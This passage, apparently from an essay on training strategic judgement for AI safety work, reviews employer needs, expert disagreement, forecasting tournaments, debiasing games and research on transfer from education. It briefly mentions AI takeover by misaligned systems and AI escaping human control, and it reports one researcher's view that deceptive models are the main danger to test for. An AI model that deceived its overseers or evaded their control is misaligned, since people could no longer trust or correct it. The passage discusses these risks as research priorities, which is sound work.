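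MATS lists strategic knowledge separately from taste. It passes on a recommendation that researchers get a broad grounding in forecasting, the economics of computing power and how AI development might go. The recommendation also includes learning which threat models are plausible, which research agendas address them and what each agenda assumes. OAISI's six-week reading group covered many of the same topics, so a short course can at least introduce them. MATS doesn't report how many employers wanted this knowledge, or whether researchers with this grounding chose better projects.

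### The gap in governance

In governance work, by contrast, interviewees said that many technically strong candidates didn't know which US government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what powers regulators have. People can learn most of this from a textbook. Employers also wanted people who could tell when a proposal was politically timely, build relationships across party lines and get things done in a bureaucracy. MATS regards these skills as tacit knowledge and thinks people need mentors and internships in government to acquire them. There is less evidence here than for technical research, because Teichman interviewed fewer governance people and the 2024 report left out governance organisations for lack of data.

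*Some talent needs in AI governance*, which draws on a small set of interviews from 2023, found that few people working on policy development could both judge whether a policy would do more good than harm and work out what a particular government or company should do to carry it out. For example, someone might first ask whether agreements to stop dangerous AI from spreading are a good idea in general, then whether certain companies should adopt a certain test. Part of the skill is knowing when the details can be ignored. Employers also had trouble finding technical researchers who could make a vague question, such as how good decentralised AI training will get, precise enough to answer. This skill is close to what Flynn called disentanglement.

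The same employers thought junior researchers often knew too few concrete facts about law, policymaking and how companies train AI systems. Some juniors put too much effort into learning who was working on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up. Writing was easier to improve than reasoning, and some juniors struggled to break a complex question into useful parts. Training could probably teach the facts and improve the writing, but probably not the judgement about whether a policy is worth having.

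Employers' estimates of how long it takes to prepare vary with the job. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reported on a survey for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Leaders said people with policy experience were among the hardest to find, yet one to three years of it seemed to be plenty for someone entering an AI policy role. Interviewees in *AI safety is maturing* (2026), which draws on seven interviews and one written response, thought the professional judgement and contacts needed for senior roles took years, and sometimes decades, to build.

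The second group also thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most non-research roles in weeks. A reader who had run a small AI safety organisation was sceptical. The reader wrote that people in the field see the world in very different ways, and that anyone who reduces those views to a few bullet points and claims to understand them is fooling themselves, a mistake the reader admitted making. Both could be right about different jobs, since a few weeks may be enough to learn which positions people hold. An operations manager might need little more, but someone who decides which agenda to fund has to judge between those positions. BlueDot, which has an interest in promoting its free 30-hour strategy course, says employers see it as a strong signal of motivation. That is a much weaker claim than saying the course improves judgement.

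Some employers may be turning away the experience they say they need. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* with over 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people in AI safety had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. The reader objected that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information and money. This is only one person's account, but it's a reason not to assume that skilled people are scarce just because employers recognise few of them.

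### Experts disagree about the answers

Suppose a programme found enough supervisors and set out to teach strategic judgement. It would still have to decide which answers to count as good. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), from the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how AI will develop, how it could go wrong and what people should do about it. The experts split on several basic questions:

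| Question | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI broadly resemble the language models of 2023? | 7 yes | 4 no |
| Is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals a convincing story? | 7 yes, to some degree | 2 no |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 likely | 1 unlikely |
| Is regulation a promising way to prevent disaster? | 7 yes | 2 unenthusiastic |
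| Is it good to campaign for a pause in AI development? | 1 yes | 3 no |

The numbers don't add up to 17 because not every topic came up in every interview. Whatever the first human-level system looks like, at least four of the eleven people in the top row were wrong. A student who picked one of those eleven at random and adopted their view had at most a 64 per cent chance of being right. The interviewer sought varied opinions, which probably made the splits look wider. But the full range of expert opinion was wider than these interviews suggest, because everyone in the sample took the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers are known for pessimism, was available.

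Two of the interviewees disagreed about nearly the same choice the team leader faces, between interpretability and evaluations. Evan Hubinger thought deception was the main danger to test for. He argued that developers can keep adjusting how they train a model, but unless they can see inside it, they won't know whether an adjustment made deception more or less likely. Ajeya Cotra thought tests of a model's behaviour could provide up to 85 per cent of what was needed, and that researchers already knew how to make progress on them. She thought interpretability might provide everything after a breakthrough, but doubted there was time to wait for one. These views are from 2023 and early 2024, and either may have changed their mind since.

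Four interviewees complained that people in AI safety already defer too much to a few prominent thinkers. A course that graded students against those thinkers' opinions would make that worse. A handful of interviewees thought people in the field spend too much time on theories of change. Richard Ngo said he mostly tries not to invent them for basic research, since the history of science is full of failed plans and accidental discoveries. If he's right, some good researchers need less strategic grounding than employers recommend.

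*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure experts' priorities more systematically. Its premise was that uncertainty about which technical directions to pursue is partly holding the field back. It asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research for importance and tractability. They rated tests for specific dangerous abilities, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents among the most promising. The ranking can guide funders, but averages may hide disagreement. An area can end up in the middle because everyone finds it mediocre or because half the experts love it and half think it useless. Because the survey covered only technical research, it can't show whether experts have moved closer together on takeover, regulation or a pause.

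### Whether programmes train too many researchers

Some people in the field think training programmes focus too much on researchers. According to *AI safety is maturing*, researchers have a visible path from courses to fellowships to jobs, while people who want to manage teams or run operations have no equivalent and usually get in through personal connections. One person who matches candidates with employers said about half the roles they fill in a year are in or close to operations. However, the head of a small research organisation said hiring such people wasn't among their main problems.

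The MATS interviews partly support the complaint. In 2024, yams and colleagues saw far more aspiring Connectors applying to programmes than employers wanted to hire, and worried that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones. A member of the interpretability team at Anthropic, a large AI company, said managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey struggled to find good chiefs of staff. But one of the MATS authors argued that each research agenda could absorb more than a hundred Iterators if there were enough managers and money. If so, the surplus of researchers is largely due to a shortage of managers.

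Organisations would still need strategic judgement if they had more managers. A research manager with a hundred applicants and room for five still has to decide which agenda gets the new staff. Several growing organisations also told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. Those organisations preferred to hire managers who worked well with others and knew a little about AI safety, and to leave strategic decisions to their existing leaders.

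## Experiments that trained people to judge better

Controlled experiments can separate what people learned from their existing ability, because researchers assign the training at random and then give everyone the same test. Psychologists have run such experiments on estimating the probability of events and on avoiding common reasoning errors. The largest used questions about world politics, which have more in common with AI strategy than laboratory puzzles do.

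### How to mark a probability

The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

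Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance. A forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90 per cent can expect a worse score of 0.25, the same as for saying 50 per cent. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

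Forecasters need two different abilities to score well. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 80 per cent of the events that someone rates at 80 per cent should occur. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Three imaginary forecasters show the difference. They answer the same 100 questions, and half of the events happen:

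| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% on every question | 50 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Discerning | 80% on one half, 20% on the other | 40 of the first 50, 10 of the rest | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% and 5% on the same two halves | 40 of the first 50, 10 of the rest | 0.18 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The overconfident forecaster's forecasts do separate the two groups of events, which makes them more useful despite their poor calibration. A course that improved only calibration might therefore have taught students little more than to be cautious.

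### Forty-five minutes of probability training

From 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's lead over the simple average of the crowd to training, teams and prediction markets, elite groups of top forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The project also ran experiments on its own forecasters, so some of these factors can be examined separately.

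Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report the first two years of the tournament. In the first year, 1,593 volunteers gave probabilities directly, and several hundred others traded in a prediction market. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83 per cent were men, and their average age was 36. The researchers randomly assigned them to probability training, training in building scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, see other people's forecasts, or join a team. The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the season, and forecasters could review it at any time. They then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and could update their answers until the question closed. Their pay did not depend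 on their accuracy, but a leaderboard displayed the best scores.

The probability module had five parts. Forecasters learned to start by asking how often the event had happened in a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. They also learned to extend historical trends cautiously, to average estimates from different sources such as polls and expert panels, and to use a mathematical model where a good one existed. The last part covered predictable biases, including overconfidence and the habit of looking only for supporting evidence. Forecasters took short quizzes to check their understanding.

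On 1 September 2011, in the first year, forecasters in the tournament were asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. Such events had happened in roughly 20 per cent of four-month periods. The project's best forecasters started near that figure and lowered it as the weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone. That is no evidence against the training, because a single question can't distinguish a bad forecast from bad luck. The researchers needed many questions and many forecasters to detect any effect.

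Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied the training over four years among people who forecast individually and attempted more than 30 questions in a season. The project used Brier's original score, which adds up the squared gap between forecast and result for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, this is double the score from counting only one outcome. A 70 per cent forecast gets 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50 per cent gets 0.50.

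| Year and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 2, both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3, with added political reasoning | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4, nearly the same as year 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

The last column is a calculation from the paper's standardised scores, which allow for some questions being harder than others. (In year 4 the paper's text attaches each group's figures to the other group, but its table puts the trained forecasters ahead.)

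A fall from 0.42 to 0.38 is about the improvement a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from being able to make forecasts at 75 per cent confidence instead of 70 per cent. That is a modest gain, but good for 45 minutes of training. Each season ran for eight to ten months, and trained forecasters were ahead at the end as well as the beginning. Because the training came at the start of every season, the results can't show whether one session would still help after two years.

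The cut-off of 30 questions could have exaggerated the benefit. In year 1, trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones, so the cut-off may have removed more of the trained group and kept the keenest. But Mellers and colleagues analysed almost everyone who gave probabilities that year and still found an advantage for training, so the cut-off probably doesn't explain the result.

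Training improved both calibration and resolution, with much stronger statistical evidence for resolution, so trained forecasters were apparently doing more than making their forecasts less extreme. All groups were still somewhat overconfident, especially when they felt certain. Forecasts of 100 per cent made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70 per cent of the time, and many forecasters did not later change them.

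### Which part of the training helped

In year 3 the researchers added a module on political reasoning. They told forecasters to find out who holds power and what those people want, learn the rules and habits of institutions, seek out other perspectives, and allow for unexpected events. This module is the part of the training closest to AI strategy, and it covers some of the knowledge that governance employers say candidates lack.

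In year 4, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used for each forecast. Chang and colleagues compared the scores and found that forecasts based on comparison classes were clearly more accurate. The political principles as a group were not associated with accuracy, and forecasts that cited other perspectives did worse than average.

Political knowledge may still be useful despite these results. Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so people who think in comparison classes may already be better forecasters, and those who looked for other perspectives may have done so when they were unsure of the answer. The researchers never gave the political module to one random group and withheld it from another. The whole course took under an hour, so the political part can't have been much more than a list of reminders about institutions. We can learn very little from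 it about the value of working in an institution for three years.

### Teamwork, selection and practice

Because the project assigned people to teams at random too, it's possible to compare teamwork with training. These are the average scores in year 2 for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life:

| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.39 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.36 |
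| In a team, no probability training | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

Joining a team improved scores by about twice as much as probability training did, and people who had both did better than people who had only one. In year 1, people who worked alone but could see others' forecasts scored better than those who couldn't see them, and teams did better still. Seeing others' forecasts therefore doesn't fully explain the teams' advantage, which probably also came from sharing news articles and criticising one another's reasons. But team members had also received extra training in how to work as a group, and this comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of discussion.

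The result is encouraging for reading groups and fellowships, but the project measured people's accuracy only while they belonged to a team. It did not have them forecast alone afterwards to test whether they had become better judges. A fellow may reason very well for six months among good colleagues and lose much of the benefit on leaving.

The superforecasters were the top 2 per cent of forecasters from year 1, and the project put 60 of them into five elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that they did not slip back towards the average in either of the next two years, as lucky guessers would have. Skill therefore explains a good deal of their success. But they also had excellent teammates, a flattering title and great enthusiasm. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared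 with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project didn't leave a comparable group of top forecasters in ordinary teams, so nobody can say how much of the 0.19 came from choosing good people and how much from putting them together.

Choosing good people also matters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. In the individual experiments, people with higher cognitive ability were more accurate in all four years. They gained slightly less from training in the first year, perhaps because they had less room to improve, but after that ability made no clear difference to the gain. A short course of this kind therefore seems to help most people by a similar amount, leaving the gaps between them roughly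 unchanged.

A season of scored forecasts doesn't seem to have taught people much by itself. Untrained forecasters who returned for year 2 had already spent a season making predictions and seeing their scores, but they averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In year 3 the returning group did slightly worse than the newcomers, with 0.36 against 0.33. Moving the best forecasters into elite teams will have raised the returning group's average score a little, making the group look less accurate, but only a few people left each condition. The questions covered unrelated events all over the world, so a lesson from one may have had little bearing on the next.

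Concentrated effort looked more useful than experience. After allowing for training and ability, people who made more forecasts on each question were more accurate in every year. Chang and colleagues suggest that training worked partly by getting people to return to their questions. Their tests clearly support this in year 1 and only just support it in year 3, although they count three years in its favour in their discussion. People who keep updating may also be those who care most about the answer. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they allowed for how often and how early people forecast, so extra updating can't fully explain the benefit of training.

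Training, ability, motivation and updating together accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in accuracy between individuals. Luck and things the researchers didn't measure, such as what each person happened to know, must explain part of the rest.

### Games and videos about bias

IARPA also paid for training to reduce cognitive biases, the predictable errors people make when they rely on instinct. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in Pittsburgh, mostly with people in their twenties. The first covered the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others), confirmation bias (seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (blaming someone's character for behaviour that the situation explains). The second covered anchoring on the first number one hears, judging probability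 by resemblance to a typical case, and assuming other people think as one does.

Participants took a test and were then randomly given either a 30-minute video or a computer game lasting about an hour. Both explained the biases and suggested remedies. In the game, players looked for a missing neighbour and made decisions designed to bring out each bias. After each level they saw how biased their choices had been and did practice problems with immediate feedback.

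In one exercise, a baker used margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and the cake turned out well. Players had to test whether the honey was responsible. They learned to remove the honey and keep everything else the same, whereas many people would keep the honey and change something else. AI researchers do much the same when they switch off one part of a training method to see whether it caused a result.

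Everyone took a second test straight afterwards. A third followed online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. Of 243 people who finished the laboratory part of the first experiment, 196 completed the follow-up, and the second experiment lost a similar share. The average fall in bias scores was as follows:

| Experiment and training | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 12 weeks |
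|---|---|---|
| First, game | 46% | 35% |
| First, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second, video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour's work or less. In the first experiment, the game's effect on overall bias was 1.68 standard deviations at first and 1.11 two months later. But there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the same kind of test three times. The researchers rotated three versions of the test, so the later ones weren't simply easier, but people could still have learned what such questions test. Two of the paper's authors worked for the companies that helped make the games, though independent analysts checked the results.

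The comparison between the game and the video is more trustworthy because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. In the first experiment, the game reduced bias more than the video did, both immediately and two months later. In the second, the game's overall lead after three months was small enough to be chance, and the video did just as well on anchoring. Practice and personal feedback could plausibly explain the game's lead, but the game also took twice as long.

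Immediately after the first experiment, people who had watched the video were better than the players at naming and recognising the biases, scoring 69 out of 100 against 59, but they committed the biases more often. Participants can evidently learn the vocabulary of good reasoning without reasoning much better. This matters for reading groups because a discussion leader will hear participants use the vocabulary before seeing whether they can apply it.

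Players also improved at forms of confirmation bias that the game hadn't covered. Two months later, they had kept at least as much of this improvement as of their improvement on the forms the game did cover. This is evidence only of near transfer, since both sets of questions belonged to the same test and players knew they were taking it.

### A business case without a warning

Researchers had suspected for decades that people avoid biases when a test reminds them to, but forget to in ordinary life. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training helped students when they didn't expect to be measured. The business school HEC Paris offered its graduate students the missing-neighbour game as free training in managerial decisions. The same students had to solve a business case in an ordinary class taught by other staff.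 No one had announced the case or connected it with the game. Some students had already played the game by then, and others hadn't because they had signed up for a later session or missed theirs.

The case put each student in charge of a motor racing team. The team could race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a certain loss. The story and the prize money made racing attractive, but the engine was almost sure to fail at that day's low temperature. Students could see this only if they compared two graphs with different scales, one of the races in which engines had failed and one of the races in which they hadn't. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a cold-weather launch in 1986.

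Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, which was the worse option. Of the 182 students trained with the game, 58.8 per cent did. The paper's abstract describes trained students as 29 per cent less likely to choose the worse option, but these rates give a reduction of about 19 per cent, or 13 percentage points.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average compared with 2.07) and barely more arguments against it. The game seems to have helped by making students less eager to build a case for racing, the tempting option, without making them much better at finding evidence against it. Sellier and colleagues treat this explanation with caution because people may write down reasons after they have decided.

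Unlike participants in the forecasting experiments, students in this study picked their own training sessions, and more careful students might have picked earlier ones. The trained group scored a little higher on a short test of careful thinking. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also remained among students who played within three days before or after the case. Of these, 48 per cent of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 73 per cent of those who hadn't. Students who sign up within the same week are probably fairly similar, so this is good evidence against a selection effect, although it covers just 94 people. The researchers did not publish their analysis plan in advance.

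It's also hard to say how long the benefit lasted. Among students who had trained eleven days earlier, 56.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who had trained six or seven weeks earlier and 72.2 per cent of untrained students. The six-to-seven-week group had only 57 members, so its difference from either of the other groups could easily be chance. PsyPost's *Rewiring Decision Making* notes that the finding rests on a single field experiment and needs replication in other settings. For now, it is a promising sign of transfer from one classroom exercise to another.

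### Structured methods for analysts

Intelligence agencies often teach judgement by giving analysts a fixed procedure to follow, in the hope that it will expose hidden assumptions. The Good Judgment Project modelled its scenario training on this approach. Forecasters learned to question their assumptions, identify what could cause each outcome, and imagine the best and worst cases. They also learned to check that the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100 per cent.

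On this evidence, structured thinking helps. Chang and colleagues found that scenario training improved individual forecasts about as much as probability training did. Mellers and colleagues, who had a larger sample, found that scenario training helped, but less than probability training. AI safety courses already use scenarios often, and a teacher could add the check on probabilities with little effort.

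The best-known structured method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, has done less well. An analyst draws up a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop people from collecting support for their first guess. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) compared working intelligence analysts who used the method with others who did not. Those who used it didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

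One possible reason is that a mark in a table doesn't show how likely each explanation was to begin with. Suppose an accidental fault is nine times as common as sabotage, and an analyst finds a clue that is twice as likely to appear after sabotage as after an accident. An accident is still four and a half times as likely as sabotage, but an analyst who marks the clue as evidence against an accident, and has no marks against sabotage, will conclude that it was sabotage. Someone comparing AI threat models this way could make the same mistake and feel more confident because the procedure was orderly.

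### Questions that someone else has already framed

Everyone in these experiments received a question that somebody else had written. Intelligence agencies chose the topics in the forecasting tournament, and staff worded each question so that it would have a definite answer by a stated date. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none in the first two years stayed open longer than 418. Forecasters learned to choose which of the tournament's questions deserved their time, but not to write their own. The business students had two options and all the data they needed.

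In AI strategy, somebody usually first has to do what Flynn called disentanglement. A forecaster can estimate how likely a company is to publish a safety report by June, but not whether safety reports matter. Training in probability might improve the estimate considerably without helping people notice when they are estimating the wrong thing.

Comparison classes, the most useful part of the training, may also be the hardest to apply. The team leader choosing between interpretability and evaluations can easily think of one, such as the share of similar projects that produced something usable within a year. To estimate the chance that AI systems escape human control, one person might look to past technologies, another to the arrival of more capable species, and a third to software failures. These give very different answers, and the module offers no way of choosing between them. Sceptics raised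 a similar objection about world politics, arguing that events such as a Greek exit from the euro were unique. Chang and colleagues reply that forecasters who used comparison classes did better on this kind of question. Their reply is fair for events that resemble earlier crises in at least some respects, which probably include some events in AI regulation or company behaviour.

Skill at estimating may not carry over from one subject to another. Morewedge and colleagues cite earlier research showing that weather forecasters give very well calibrated probabilities of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge. Politics is closer to AI strategy than rain is to general knowledge, so the drop in calibration may be smaller, but only a test on AI questions could show by how much.

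As with choosing research projects, a handful of results can't separate skill from luck, even with a perfect scoring system. Suppose events of some kind happen 60 per cent of the time. A forecaster who knows this always says 60 per cent, while one who doesn't always says 50. The first forecaster's average advantage is just 0.01 points per question on the simple Brier scale, but luck shifts the gap on any one question by about 0.1. The advantage would reach twice the size of the random error only after around 380 independent questions. The experimenters could detect small improvements because they pooled results from hundreds of people answering dozens of questions a year, which no strategist working alone can do.

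## What long education does for reasoning

An hour of training can remind people to look for similar past cases, but it can't teach them much history, law or economics. A degree takes years, and its defenders often claim that it also prepares students for problems nobody on the course foresaw. The claim is very old. Plato urged the leading men of the state to study arithmetic because he thought it made even dull people quicker, and European schools later taught Latin and Greek partly to improve pupils' reasoning. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes how psychologists turned against this idea in the early twentieth century. Edward Thorndike, for example, had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape, and found that this did little to improve their estimates of other rectangles.

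A broad education might help a strategist by teaching general methods of reasoning that work on almost any subject, or by supplying knowledge that strategic questions require, such as how legislatures work or why past treaties failed. The argument for general methods depends heavily on far transfer. The argument for knowledge does so less, because someone who has studied treaties and is then asked about one is working in the same subject.

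### How far a historian has to transfer

Psychologists have argued about far transfer for over a century, partly because they use the term for very different things. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), tried to sort out the confusion with nine dimensions on which learning and use can differ, three for what a person carries over and six for the circumstances.

Suppose a historian writes a doctoral thesis on Cold War negotiations over nuclear inspections. Five years later she takes a job in AI governance, and a minister's office asks her whether rival countries would let inspectors into their data centres.

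| Dimension | What can differ | The historian's case |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A principle: ask who wrote a document and what they wanted from it |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | A better approach; speed matters little |
| Memory demands | Whether anyone prompts the person to use the skill | Nobody does, so she has to notice that it applies |
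| Knowledge domain | The subject | From nuclear inspections to AI inspections |
| Physical context | The place | From an archive to a government office |
| Temporal context | The time since learning | Five years |
| Functional context | Academic or practical use | From a thesis to a minister's decision |
| Social context | Alone or with others | From solitary work to a team of lawyers and engineers |
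| Modality | Written, spoken or another form | From a long text to a ten-minute briefing |

Her case is far transfer on most of these dimensions, but the subject is fairly close. A thesis on medieval monasteries would have been much further away in subject, even if everything else in the table stayed the same. What she carries over also matters. She can use a fact for as long as she remembers it, such as the fact that Soviet leaders in the 1950s treated Western proposals for inspection as a cover for spying. The habit of asking what a document's author wanted will help her only if she thinks of it while reading a company's safety report.

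Detterman (1993) argued that people rarely transfer what they learn to new situations. Barnett and Ceci, however, found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions. They thought that researchers had left critical conditions untested, and that estimating a single effect size for far transfer was misguided. It therefore makes more sense to ask which kinds of learning carry over, and how far, than whether education transfers in general.

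### Two years of graduate school

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan. In the autumn of 1983 they gave a reasoning test to first-year and third-year students. Two years later they retested many of the first-years with a different version. The retest is better evidence than the comparison between first-years and third-years because it follows the same people.

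The test took 40 to 60 minutes and covered several kinds of reasoning. One question asked why the leading baseball batter often averages .450 after two weeks, when nobody in the major leagues has ever finished a season that high. The right answer was that a high early average may be a fluke. In another, a mayor defended an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime had fallen by 12 per cent. Students had to pick the fact that would most weaken this defence. The right answer was that crime had fallen by 18 per cent in the two nearest cities of similar size.

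Other questions tested reasoning about if-then rules. In one, students played an airport official in Manila who had to check that everyone entering the country had been inoculated against cholera. One side of each passenger's form showed whether the passenger was entering or in transit, and the other side listed inoculations. The correct answer was to turn over the forms marked "entering" and the forms that didn't list cholera. The researchers also included ordinary verbal questions as a control, because they expected students in every field to improve slightly on those.

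| Field | Students retested | Statistics and research methods | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | Large improvement | Improvement |
| Medicine | 87 | Improvement | Improvement |
| Law | 77 | No clear change | Improvement |
| Chemistry | 18 | No clear change | No improvement |

These results match what each field teaches. Psychology students learn statistics and use it in research on people. Medical students read original studies and learn how often tests give false alarms, and their teachers ask them whether a particular test is worth doing on a particular patient. Law students get a lot of practice with permissions and obligations, which have an if-then form. In chemistry a cause usually produces its effect every time, so beginners have little need for statistics or comparison groups.

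Students chose their own fields, so the study can't rule out a selection effect. But the students whom Lehman and colleagues retested had started with similar scores on statistics, methods and if-then rules across the four fields, which makes such an effect less likely. Verbal scores rose by only 4 to 14 per cent, so psychologists' large gain in statistics was not just due to growing older. Medical students who took the test twice within about six weeks did no better the second time, so familiarity with the test doesn't explain the gains. Many weaker chemists dropped out, which should have made third-year chemists look better than first-years, yet they still showed no advantage in statistics or methods.

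The researchers repeated the comparison with psychology and chemistry students at the University of California, Los Angeles. First-year students in the social branches of psychology got 40.5 per cent of the statistics and methods questions right, and third-years got 64.2 per cent. Chemistry students' scores went from 29.0 to 33.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Psychology students in branches closer to biology did not improve, but there were only 17 of them. The researchers separated out this group after noticing that psychology's overall gain was smaller than at Michigan.

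Some of these lessons apply directly to AI strategy. If a company says that accidents fell by 12 per cent after it introduced a new safety test, a strategist should ask what happened at companies without the test. Psychology graduates are apparently more likely than chemistry graduates to see the need for this comparison, at least on a multiple-choice test taken in a quiet room.

People have more trouble when they aren't given options to choose from. *Education and a Civil Society*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes researchers asking people why a restaurant that served an excellent first meal tends to disappoint on later visits. First-year undergraduates almost always suggested a cause, such as a change of chef. Undergraduates who had taken statistics often said the first meal might have been good by chance, and psychology graduate students usually gave a statistical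 answer, often a good one. The comparison was informal and between different people, so those who went on to graduate school may have reasoned better to begin with. Still, the graduate students thought of the statistical idea without a prompt, as the historian would have to.

These results are good evidence that some methods of reasoning carry over from a degree to everyday problems, but weaker evidence that people need a degree to learn them. In earlier experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, brief training in statistics also improved people's reasoning about everyday problems, and it helped about as much on subjects the training hadn't covered as on those it had. Short instruction about obligations helped people with if-then problems, whereas an entire university course in formal logic did not. So the choice of rules may matter more than the length of the course. People seem to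 learn rules more easily when they already partly know them from ordinary life, which often involves promises and lucky streaks but seldom formal proofs.

Another possible explanation for the psychologists' gains is that they learned a long list of common problems in studies of people, such as volunteers differing from everyone else, rather than an abstract rule about comparison. The test questions were mostly about people, so either kind of learning would have raised their scores. A psychologist who had learned the rule could apply it straight away to a claim about neural networks, while one who had learned the list would first have to learn the common problems in neural network experiments.

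### Critical thinking at university

Huber and Kuncel, in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), combined 71 research reports spanning 48 years. They estimated that four years of college move a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd in critical thinking skill, a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. Students also became more inclined to think critically.

Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) criticizes most studies on the subject for testing students when they arrive and again when they leave, without a comparison group of people who didn't go to college. The 0.6 is therefore better read as the total improvement during college, some of which could come from age or from experience outside the classroom.

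Many universities have tried to do better by adding courses in critical thinking. Huber and Kuncel found that this extra teaching did not produce larger gains in the long run, according to *Study Snapshot* (2015), a summary from AERA, which published their meta-analysis. Nursing students gained no more than other students, even though nursing programmes require critical thinking as a skill. Huber also pointed out that teaching critical thinking takes time away from writing, mathematics and technical skills.

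Dedicated courses may still teach something. A student who takes one in the first year could move ahead before classmates catch up by writing essays and attending seminars. The tests may also miss some of what the courses teach. Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German university service that reviews education research, notes that the results of another large meta-analysis of critical thinking instruction depended partly on the study design and the type of test.

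Huber and Kuncel found no conclusive evidence of differences between undergraduate subjects. This need not contradict the Michigan study, because general tests of critical thinking combine many abilities into one score. A psychology student who improved in statistics and a law student who improved in if-then reasoning could end up with the same total.

The gains have also shrunk over the decades. Huber and Kuncel did not treat the decline as proof that teaching has got worse. Students may now arrive with more of these skills, or universities may admit more people who are not ready to learn them. Employers should still be careful about treating a degree as evidence of good reasoning. The OECD's *Does Higher Education Teach Students to Think Critically?* draws on tests of problem solving, analytic reasoning and communication in six countries between 2016 and 2021, and concludes that a degree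 is a poor indicator of a person's level in such skills. Most graduates may still have improved, because this finding is about how much they differ from one another.

### A semester of drawing arguments

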